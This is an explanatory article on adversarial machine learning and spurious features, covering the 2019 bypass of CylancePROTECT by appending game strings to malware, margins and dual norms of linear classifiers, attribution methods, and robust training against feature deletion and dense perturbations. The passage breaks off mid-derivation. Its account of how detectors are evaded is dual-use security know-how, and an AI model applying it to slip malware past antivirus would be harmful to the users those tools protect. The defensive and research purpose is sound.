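# Why models that rely on a few input variables are easier to manipulate, and how reliance on spurious features is diagnosed

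## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a file, an email or a photograph, and assigns it a label. The people who train it choose the examples and the training method, but they rarely choose which properties of the input the model will use. This matters for security because anyone who can change those properties may be able to change the label. It also matters for reliability because a model can do well on test data by using a property unrelated to the task, then fail where that property no longer correlates with the label. Security researchers study the first problem as adversarial machine learning. The second is called shortcut learning, spurious correlation or the Clever Hans effect, among other names. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. Delzer and Bender (2026),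 in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one of these names mostly cite others who use the same one.

In July 2019, both problems appeared in one commercial product, CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program that judges files with a neural network and scores them from −1,000 (worst) to 1,000. Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, announced that it could make the program pass known malware as harmless. Its researchers appended strings from a video game to malicious files without changing the malicious code. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the added strings moved the WannaCry ransomware from −1,000 to 545 and the hacking tool Mimikatz from −799 to 998.

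The trick's success rate is disputed. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice of the flaw, cited a reported success rate of about 85% of the malicious files tested, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. It added that an attacker would need little effort either way. The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and announced a three-part fix. The company added anti-tampering controls to the parser, which extracts measurements from a file, changed the model to detect when certain features become "proportionally overweight", and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

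The CERT Coordination Center described the flaw as "over-reliance on specific details", a common weakness of machine learning, and expected no easy solution. It thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. Five weeks later, the vendor's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, a testing firm the vendor had engaged, had modified malware in the same way and in some others, and that the updated product caught every sample. This is good evidence about the modifications SE Labs tried, but the CERT Coordination Center was worried about those nobody had tried yet, based on experience with other neural networks, such as those for face recognition.

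A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use. It may be a single input variable, such as a word, a pixel or a permission, or a pattern made of several, like the colour of a bird's wing. BlackBerry Cylance told its customers that a feature is any aspect of a file that someone can interpret or measure. A model *relies* on a feature to the degree that changing it, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the output. By that measure, CylancePROTECT relied heavily on the game's strings, which moved WannaCry's score by 1,545 points on a 2,000-point scale with the rest of the file unchanged.

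The doctored files were *adversarial inputs*. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) gives the usual definition: for a model $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial input $x^\star$ is one for which $f(x^\star) \neq y$ and the distance $d(x, x^\star)$ is at most some small $\epsilon$. The distance limit is meant to keep the true label the same. A person would still see the same thing in an altered photograph, and altered malware must still do its damage.

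### Spurious features and shortcuts

Vice reported that Cylance had whitelisted certain families of legitimate programs because the engine kept raising false alarms on them. Among ordinary files, the game's strings were therefore decent evidence of a harmless program, though they do nothing to make a program harmless. A *spurious feature* is one that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

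Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a well-known dataset of bird photographs, which a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. But a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, so the background is spurious when the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one. The correlation in this example exists in nature, but others come only from how someone collected the data, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature.

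The word "spurious" has other definitions. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, though *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a correlation can be dependable. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides from night-time light reasonably well. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training, but not once the model is in use. By that definition, the lake is not spurious as long as waterbirds stay on the water. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition. It compares features in pairs and looks at which one the model wrongly follows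 when they conflict.

The definition by task seems the most useful for questions of manipulation, because an attacker can change the circumstances deliberately. For example, the game's strings were associated with harmless files until somebody attached them to WannaCry.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned from a spurious feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguished the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a network learns. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified these pictures in at least three ways, by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. It learned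 to use location. Its accuracy was high on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere. Testing on more pictures with the old layout could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

### Correlation, use and control

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model uses it, and that an attacker can control it. Any of them can be true without the others.

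A feature can predict the label without the network using it. In the stars and moons example, shape and size also predicted the label, but the network used location. A network can even rely too heavily on the less predictive of two features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two features, one that indicated the right label 90% of the time and one that did so 85% of the time. They then made the less predictive feature easier to extract by scaling up its signal 64-fold. Networks trained on these data relied on that feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would have. Correlations in the training data can therefore suggest which features a model might rely on, but finding out which ones it uses requires testing the model.

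An attacker's control over a feature depends on how they can change the input without spoiling it. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, studied Drebin, a malware detector for Android apps that records whether each of more than a million items, such as a permission or a system call, is present in an app. An attacker can add an unused permission without harming the app, but removing an existing permission may break it. If malware makes its money by sending text messages, a detector can therefore rely on the permission to send them with little risk. The same detector is vulnerable if it also treats some harmless-looking item that anyone can add as evidence that an app is safe. In the Cylance case, the strings correlated with the label, the model used them, and an attacker could add them at will.

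A spurious feature may involve few input variables or many. It may sit in one place, like a copyright tag in the corner of horse pictures or a hospital's metal token on an X-ray. It may also be spread across the image. Delzer and Bender mention models that "detected" cancer from the staining typical of a particular laboratory, which tints the tissue itself, and Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, almost invisible to people, that networks pick up from photographs. Removing a feature of that kind means changing a great many pixels. A model may also rely on only one feature, and that feature may be legitimate. A fever alarm that reads a single thermometer relies on the right measurement, but anyone who can warm the thermometer can set it off. Reliance on few inputs and reliance on spurious features therefore need separate tests.

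### The linear classifier and its margin

A linear classifier makes these ideas exact. Drebin is one, and Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, note that the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin relies on one as well. The model multiplies each input variable $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$:

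$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

The model labels an input $x$ malicious if its score $g(x)$ is zero or more, and harmless otherwise. The *margin* is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. It is $g(x)$ for a malicious input and $-g(x)$ for a harmless one, so a negative margin means the model mislabeled the input.

An invented detector has $b = -1$ and four yes-or-no features: the app sends text messages (weight 2), reads the phone's identity number (weight 1), contacts an unknown server (weight 0.5), and contains strings from a popular game (weight −4). A malicious app with only the first three features scores $2 + 1 + 0.5 - 1 = 2.5$, so its margin is 2.5. If its author stops it from contacting the server, the score falls to 2 and the detector still catches it. If the author instead adds the game strings, the score falls to −1.5 and the detector misses the app.

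In a linear model, changing input $i$ by an amount $\delta_i$ always moves the score by $w_i \delta_i$, whatever the other inputs are, so the weights measure reliance directly if the inputs are on comparable scales. An attacker who can only add features gains nothing from those with positive weights, however large, and needs features whose negative weights add up to more than the margin in size. In a neural network like Cylance's, however, the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others.

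### Limits on the attacker

An attacker who can change anything can always succeed by submitting a completely different input, so analyses limit how much the attacker can change. Demontis and colleagues define the attack as finding the input $x'$ with the lowest score $g(x')$ among all inputs within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. They assume the attacker knows the model perfectly, which is the worst case for the defender.

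The size of the change $\delta = x' - x$ depends on how one measures distance. Four measures are common, and they are called norms, although the first is not strictly one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists the largest changes, or budgets, that researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

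| What the budget limits | Symbol | Formula | Usual budget on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | $\ell_0$ | count of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | 360 |
| Total change | $\ell_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$ | 24 |
| Euclidean distance | $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.5 |
| Largest change to any input | $\ell_\infty$ | $\max_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$ | 8/255 |

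These budgets allow very different changes. Shifting every number in the picture by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, is within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. But the total change is then about 96 and the Euclidean distance about 1.7, far over the limits in the second and third rows. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 uses a small part of the $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ budgets but exceeds the other two. None of the four perfectly measures what people see as similar, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledged for the three it used, and for malware, human perception is barely relevant.

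A *sparse attack* changes a few inputs by as much as the attacker likes, while a *dense attack* changes many or all inputs by a small amount each. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a spammer, who wants to alter as few words as possible so that the message still makes sense. Someone doctoring an image, by contrast, may do better to alter every pixel a little, which looks like a faint blur, than to alter a few pixels a lot, which leaves scattered specks. A model that concentrates its weight on a few features is especially vulnerable to sparse attacks.

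Researchers usually count attacks under $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ budgets as sparse and those under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets as dense. *USAD* (2026), a work on detecting adversarial inputs, does the same. But an $\ell_1$ attack may not be sparse, because the budget caps only the total size of the changes, and the attacker can concentrate them on a few inputs or spread them over many. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) varied how much concentration it permitted and found differences in the attacks' success that a single test without a cap on concentration does not show. For yes-or-no features, every change has size 1, so the total change equals the number of inputs changed. Melis and colleagues can therefore use an $\ell_1$ limit for an attacker who adds a fixed number of items to an app.

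### Attribution

A neural network has no single weight per input from which to read its reliance. Researchers often compute an *attribution* instead, a score for each input that is meant to say how much it contributed to one decision. Many methods start from the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes as input $i$ changes slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies this slope by the value of the input:

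$$A_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the malicious app above, it gives 2, 1 and 0.5 to the three features that are present. It gives 0 to the game strings because they are absent, even though their gradient is −4 and adding them would reverse the decision. This kind of attribution accounts for what is in the input, so a defender who wants to know what an attacker might add has to look at the gradients too.

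A slope at one point can also mislead, because a network's output may have levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* as a remedy. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image. The method then averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance that input $i$ has travelled:

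$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores for all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, the slope is the same everywhere, and both formulas reduce to $w_i x_i$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that removing one input at a time and recording the drop in output gives the same number.

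Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input to show that gradient times input and integrated gradients can give different scores. The network's output is $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so $x$ accounts for the whole difference. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, where the output has already reached its maximum, the same input gets a score of 0. Experiments are needed to determine whether either formula finds what a large trained network relies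 on.

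## Why weight on a few inputs helps an attacker who can change only a few

In a linear classifier the weights measure reliance directly, so simple arithmetic gives the damage an attacker can do. Let $y$ be the correct label, +1 for a malicious input and −1 for a harmless one. The margin is then $y\,g(x)$, and it splits into a constant and one term for each input:

$$y\,g(x) = yb + \sum_j y\,w_j x_j$$

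The term $y\,w_j x_j$ is the *contribution* of input $j$. It is positive if the input pushes the score towards the correct label. Deleting the input, which here means setting it to zero, removes only this term. An attacker who can delete $K$ inputs does the most damage by deleting those with the $K$ largest positive contributions, which lowers the margin by the sum of those contributions.

Two models can have the same margin but lose very different amounts of it when one input is deleted. Take two invented detectors with 20 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and no constant term. Model A has a weight of 5 on two inputs and ignores the other 18. Model B has a weight of 0.5 on all 20. On a malicious input where every value is +1, both score 10. Deleting one input that the model uses lowers A's score to 5 and B's to 9.5.

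Flipping an input from +1 to −1 lowers the score by twice as much as deleting it, because the input's contribution changes sign instead of falling to zero. One flip brings A's score down to the threshold of zero, and a second brings it to −10. B's score drops by 1 point per flip and reaches the threshold after ten flips.

A is weaker than B only against an attacker who knows which two inputs carry A's weight and can target them. An attacker who flips one of the 20 inputs at random has a one in ten chance of hitting a weighted input of A and removing 10 points, so the average loss is 1 point, the same as for B.

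B's advantage also depends on the inputs having a limited range. If an attacker could set an input to any number, setting one of B's to −19 would cancel the other nineteen. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) notes that every linear classifier fails completely against an attacker who can change a few inputs without limit. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) analyses a remedy, discarding the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest contributions before adding the rest. As the number of inputs $d$ grows, this rule does as well as the best classifier would without an attacker, provided the attacker changes at most about $\sqrt{d}$ inputs.

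The remedy still works only when many inputs carry evidence. With $k = 1$ and one input set to an extreme value, B discards that input and one other and keeps a score of 9. A discards the corrupted input and the only other input it gives weight to, so its score is zero.

### Budgets and dual norms

Suppose now that inputs can take any value, and that the size of the attacker's change $\delta$ is limited to $\epsilon$. The best attack depends on how size is measured. If the limit is on the total change across inputs, the attacker changes only the input with the largest weight, because each unit of change there moves the score the most. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight. If the limit applies to each input separately, the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction.

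| What the budget $\epsilon$ limits | Margin lost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_\infty$, the largest weight | $5\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$ | $7.07\epsilon$ | $2.24\epsilon$ |
| Largest change to any input ($\ell_\infty$) | $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' sizes | $10\epsilon$ | $10\epsilon$ |

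All three rows follow one rule: the loss is the budget times the *dual norm* of the weights. The dual norm, $\lVert w \rVert_*$, is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score:

$$\lVert w \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le 1} w \cdot \delta$$

The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are each other's duals, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own. Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the budget an attacker needs to reach the threshold. For total change, the budget is 2 for A and 20 for B, which matches the one flip and ten flips above, because each flip changes an input by 2. For Euclidean distance, it is 1.41 for A and 4.47 for B, and for the cap, it is 1 for both.

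A is therefore ten times as vulnerable as the other model to an attacker who can concentrate the whole change on one input, about three times as vulnerable under a Euclidean budget, and equally vulnerable under a cap on each input. For some other pairs of models, the cap reverses the order. The $\ell_0$ count has no dual norm, so finding the largest effect of deletions or flips still requires adding up the $K$ largest contributions.

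### Training against the worst case

The rule can also guide how to train a model against a given attacker. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a standard method for training linear classifiers. It chooses the weights that minimise the total *hinge loss*, $[1 - y\,g(x)]_+$, over the training examples, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. An example with a margin of 1 or more has zero loss, and each unit of margin below that adds 1 to the loss. To stop the model from fitting noise, engineers usually add a penalty on the size of the weights, called *regularisation*.

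Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is also a defence against worst-case changes. They imagined an opponent who alters the training examples to make the hinge loss as large as possible, with a budget $c$ for the sizes of all the changes added together. Preparing for this opponent is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm:

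$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le c}\ \sum_i \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big]_+ \;=\; \min_{w,b}\ c\,\lVert w \rVert_* + \sum_i \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big]_+$$

The proof follows from the margin rule. Changing example $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\lVert \delta_i \rVert \lVert w \rVert_*$, and its hinge loss rises by no more than that. Over all the examples, the loss can therefore rise by at most $c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$. The opponent achieves this maximum by spending the whole budget on an example that the model already gets wrong, where every bit of lost margin adds to the loss. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier labels all the training examples correctly, so such an example always exists. (In 2013, Forghani and Sadoghi, in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, gave a counterexample to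 another result in the paper, about nonlinear versions of the method. It does not concern this one.)

The usual SVM penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights, which guards against an attacker with a Euclidean budget. For a sparse attacker with a budget for total change, the matching penalty is on the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues drew this conclusion for security, and noted that strong regularisation of this kind tends to push all weights to the same small size, which turns models like A into models like B. For a dense attacker who can shift every input slightly, the matching penalty is on the sum of the weights, which favours sparse models. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes a similar result for regression, where sparsity is "a consequence of robustness".

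Xu and colleagues' opponent has one budget for the entire training set, but a spammer can alter every message. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses a budget for each example instead, with the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss. For an attacker who can shift each input by up to $c$, the worst-case loss is

$$\sum_i \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i \,+\, c \lVert w \rVert_1}\big)$$

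The dual norm now appears in each example's loss, where it reduces that example's margin by the most an attacker could remove. The penalty therefore has little effect on examples whose margins are far larger than that. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic for noise, because they allow the worst change to every example at once. That assumption is realistic when an attacker deliberately alters each message.

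In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analysed models with many inputs and found that, when training data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attacker's changes grow.

### Evenness

Demontis and colleagues measure how widely a model spreads its weight by its *evenness*:

$$E = \frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{d\,\lVert w \rVert_\infty}$$

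$E$ is the average size of the weights divided by the size of the largest. With $d$ inputs, it ranges from $1/d$, when one input has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equally large. Model A has $E = 10/(20 \times 5) = 0.1$, and model B has $E = 10/(20 \times 0.5) = 1$.

Rearranging the formula gives $\lVert w \rVert_\infty = \lVert w \rVert_1 / (dE)$. If two models have the same number of inputs and the same sum of weights, the loss under a total-change budget is therefore inversely proportional to evenness, so A loses ten times as much as B. If the sums differ, evenness alone does not determine which model loses more.

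Evenness also ignores the direction an attacker can move an input. The four-feature detector in the previous section, with weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and −4, has an evenness of $7.5/(4 \times 4)$, or about 0.47. Changing the −4 to +4 would not change this, but an attacker who can only add features could no longer evade the detector. Demontis and colleagues encountered this problem with malicious PDF files, where attackers can easily add keywords but cannot easily remove them. They recommended other measures for such cases.

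### A game of deletion

Before this theory was available, Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, developed a defence specifically against deletions. They had in mind dead camera pixels and spam words that go out of use, such as "hurricane". To avoid guessing how often each input would vanish, they set up a game between two players. One player picks the weights, and the other deletes up to $K$ inputs from each example, choosing a different set for each if that does more harm. The first player looks for the weights with the smallest worst-case loss, which makes this a *minimax* problem.

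The worst-case hinge loss for example $i$ is

$$\big[1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i + s_i\big]_+$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions. With $K = 2$ and the input on which both models score 10, A's loss is $[1 - 10 + 10]_+ = 1$ and B's is $[1 - 10 + 1]_+ = 0$.

The difficulty is that $s_i$ depends on which inputs the second player deletes, and that choice changes whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis removed the difficulty in two steps. First, they let the second player delete fractions of inputs, as long as the fractions add up to $K$. This makes no difference to the result, because the damage is linear in the fractions and whole deletions remain optimal. Second, they used a standard result, linear programming duality, to replace the maximum with a minimum of equal value:

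$$s_i = \min_{z_i,\,v_{ij}}\ K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij} \quad \text{where } z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i\, w_j x_{ij} \text{ and } v_{ij} \ge 0$$

The total counts $z_i$ once for each of the $K$ deletions, then adds $v_{ij}$ for any contribution larger than $z_i$ to cover the excess. The total is lowest when $z_i$ equals the $K$th largest contribution, and it then equals the sum of the $K$ largest. For model A and $K = 1$, setting $z_i = 5$ and every $v_{ij} = 0$ gives a total of 5.

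Both players' problems are now minimisations, so they combine into one:

$$\min\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum_i \big[1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i + t_i\big]_+ \quad \text{where } t_i \ge K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}$$

with the same conditions on $z_i$ and $v_{ij}$ as before. The constant $C$ sets the balance between small weights and low loss. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem for which efficient solvers exist. It is much larger than ordinary SVM training, because it has a separate unknown for every input of every example. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand inputs.

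They tested the method on artificial data with 20 features. They generated the labels with a logistic rule that put a weight of 5 on the first feature and −2 on each of the others, so any sensible method would rely heavily on the first. They trained an ordinary SVM and their own method with $K = 1$, then deleted the first feature from the test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose steadily, while their method's stayed about the same.

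In this test the first feature was a legitimate predictor of the label, and relying on it was correct until it disappeared, so the weakness came only from concentrating weight on it. The test was also favourable to the method, because the only feature that ever disappeared was the one the method's assumed opponent would usually have deleted first.

The second test used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit. The models had to tell pairs of similar digits apart with up to 150 pixels missing, and the minimax method again lost less accuracy than the SVM. Globerson and Roweis found that deleting the 50 pixels the imagined opponent would choose made a "five" resemble a "three". But the pixels missing from the test images were chosen at random, and random deletions do less harm than the same number of well-chosen ones, so the best setting for telling 4 from 7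 with 50 pixels missing was $K = 25$.

### Limiting the largest weight

Globerson and Roweis kept the SVM's usual Euclidean penalty, but Dekel and Shamir (2008) argued in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* that this was the wrong choice. A Euclidean penalty still allows a large weight on one feature if the other weights are small, and an $\ell_1$ penalty favours concentration even more. They wrote that "sparsity actually makes a classifier more susceptible to adversarial feature-corrupting noise". Their method limits the size of every weight. It also gives each feature a value and assumes the attacker can delete any set of features whose total value is within a budget.

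Dekel and Shamir illustrated the problem with 1,000 artificial examples that had 20 ordinary features. They labeled the examples with a linear rule on those features, then flipped each label with a probability of 20%. They added two more features, both exact copies of the final label. When they removed one copy from the test data, an SVM and their own method both made no errors. When they removed both, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing. The 20 ordinary features were still there, but the SVM had put essentially all its weight on the two copies. Their method's error was 22%, close to the best possible result with a fifth of the labels flipped.

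The comparison favors the researchers' method because they gave it information about the attack that the SVM lacked. They assigned each copy ten times the value of an ordinary feature and set the attacker's budget to 20, exactly enough to delete both copies. Still, the SVM's failure shows that a model can ignore good evidence when something more predictive is available, and that high accuracy on intact data doesn't reveal this.

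In a longer version of the work, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) simulated an informed attacker, who ranks the features by contribution relative to value and removes them from the top until the budget runs out. On images of digits, their methods clearly outperformed both an SVM and Globerson and Roweis's method. On a spam dataset and a set of breast tumour measurements, they tied with Globerson and Roweis's method.

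Dekel and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Their approach assumes that many features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels do, so that the remaining features can replace the lost ones, but the tumour data had only ten features. Similarly, model B is a good detector only if all 20 of its inputs are informative. If 18 of them were noise, spreading weight over them would make the detector less accurate.

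Even the results on digits depended on making it harder for the attacker to delete the more informative pixels. When every pixel counted equally toward the attacker's limit, a small limit was enough to ruin all the classifiers, including the new ones. Dekel and colleagues therefore made the more informative pixels count for more, reasoning that engineers could protect those pixels with better sensors. They also did not expect their methods to defeat a persistent attacker. Spreading the weight over more features delays a spammer who corrupts one feature after another, but the spammer will eventually get through, and the defender will have to design new features.

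### Random deletions instead of the worst ones

Preparing for the worst case may be unnecessary if deletions are accidental. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) trained models to do well on average when inputs disappear at random. Each input is zero with probability $q$, and the remaining inputs are scaled up by $1/(1-q)$ so that the average score stays the same. They calculated the expected loss over all possible deletions, or an approximation to it, instead of generating many damaged copies of each example.

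They then repeated Globerson and Roweis's digit test on a larger scale, with all ten digits and 60,000 training images. With half the pixels missing, their training cut the error of a logistic model by 60%. This model also beat the minimax method at every level of deletion, while versions with two other loss functions beat it only when many pixels were missing. Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that it is better to prepare for the average case than for the worst.

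For broken sensors, this is a strong objection. The minimax method did worse on the kind of test its inventors had chosen, and the method that beat it takes less computing. But the test removed pixels at random, exactly as the better method assumed, and the researchers had tuned both methods on images with the same proportion missing. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who picks the pixels. Van der Maaten and colleagues described the adversarial case as much rarer in practice, but that is hardly true of spam or malware.

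Training for random deletions also discourages concentration. If inputs are +1 or −1, the scheme makes the score vary around its average with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;\lVert w \rVert_2$$

For $q = 0.5$, this is 7.07 for model A and 2.24 for model B, the same as under the Euclidean budget. A loses both its weighted inputs a quarter of the time, while B loses all 20 about once in a million. A method that minimises average loss will therefore tend to select B if the two are equally accurate on intact data. The two approaches differ more on how far to spread the weight than on whether to spread it.

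In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a broad family of models that includes logistic regression, training on random deletions is the solution to a minimax game. The opponent multiplies the inputs by random noise, and the most harmful noise it can choose is random deletion. But it has to corrupt each input independently of the others, a restriction that doesn't apply to an attacker who reads the weights and deletes the $K$ largest contributions.

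## Why reliance on many weak inputs helps an attacker who can change all of them slightly

Spreading weight over 20 inputs protected model B from an attacker who changes only a few of them, but it gave B no advantage over model A against an attacker who can shift every input by up to $\epsilon$. Both models started with a margin of 10 and lost $10\epsilon$. They did equally well because every input in that example was strong evidence, with a value of +1 on a malicious file. Real detectors often use many inputs because each one is weak evidence, and in that case a model that relies on only a few inputs can be safer.

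Model C, a third invented detector, has 2,000 inputs. Each has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 on a typical malicious file, so the score is again $2{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 10$. Reducing one input by 2 lowers C's score by one point, the same as for B. But reducing every input by 0.01 brings C's score to zero, while A's score stays above zero under any shift smaller than 1.

For a linear model without a constant term, the budget this attacker needs, the margin divided by the dual norm, is a weighted average of the inputs' strengths:

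$$\epsilon^* = \frac{y\,g(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_1} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert\, s_i}{\sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert}$$

where $s_i = y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,x_i$ is how far input $i$ points towards the correct label. Adding more inputs of the same strength doesn't change the average, but adding weaker ones lowers it.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to explain why imperceptible changes fool image classifiers. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If an attacker can change each input by at most $\epsilon$, a linear model's score can fall by up to $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, which equals $\epsilon m n$ for a model with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average size of $m$. The possible effect on the score therefore grows in proportion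 to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network, gave to a photograph by altering each number in it by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

The changes have to be coordinated. If all the weights have size $m$ and each input moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 inputs, a coordinated change moves the score 100 times as far. This is also why training on random noise does little to prepare a model for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on the attacker's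 changes, called *adversarial training*, cut it to 17.9%.

The best dense attack on a linear model shifts every input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Using this attack to shift every pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. For a neural network, they used the signs of the gradient instead, which treats the network as linear around the input.

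Many networks are only piecewise linear, meaning they divide the possible inputs into regions and are linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. This rules out the simplest version of the linear account, which assumes that the network is linear along that whole path. But small effects can still add up across regions if the slopes on either side of each boundary are similar, and the success of the gradient-sign attack suggests that they often are.

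The linear approximation is much less accurate when the attacker changes single pixels completely. In nine image networks trained to resist dense attacks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 between the gradient-predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel. Calculations for sparse attacks on linear models are therefore only a rough guide to networks.

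### One strong feature against ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple case in which strong and weak features compete. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, and each of $d$ weak features is a noisy number whose average leans slightly towards the label:

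$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

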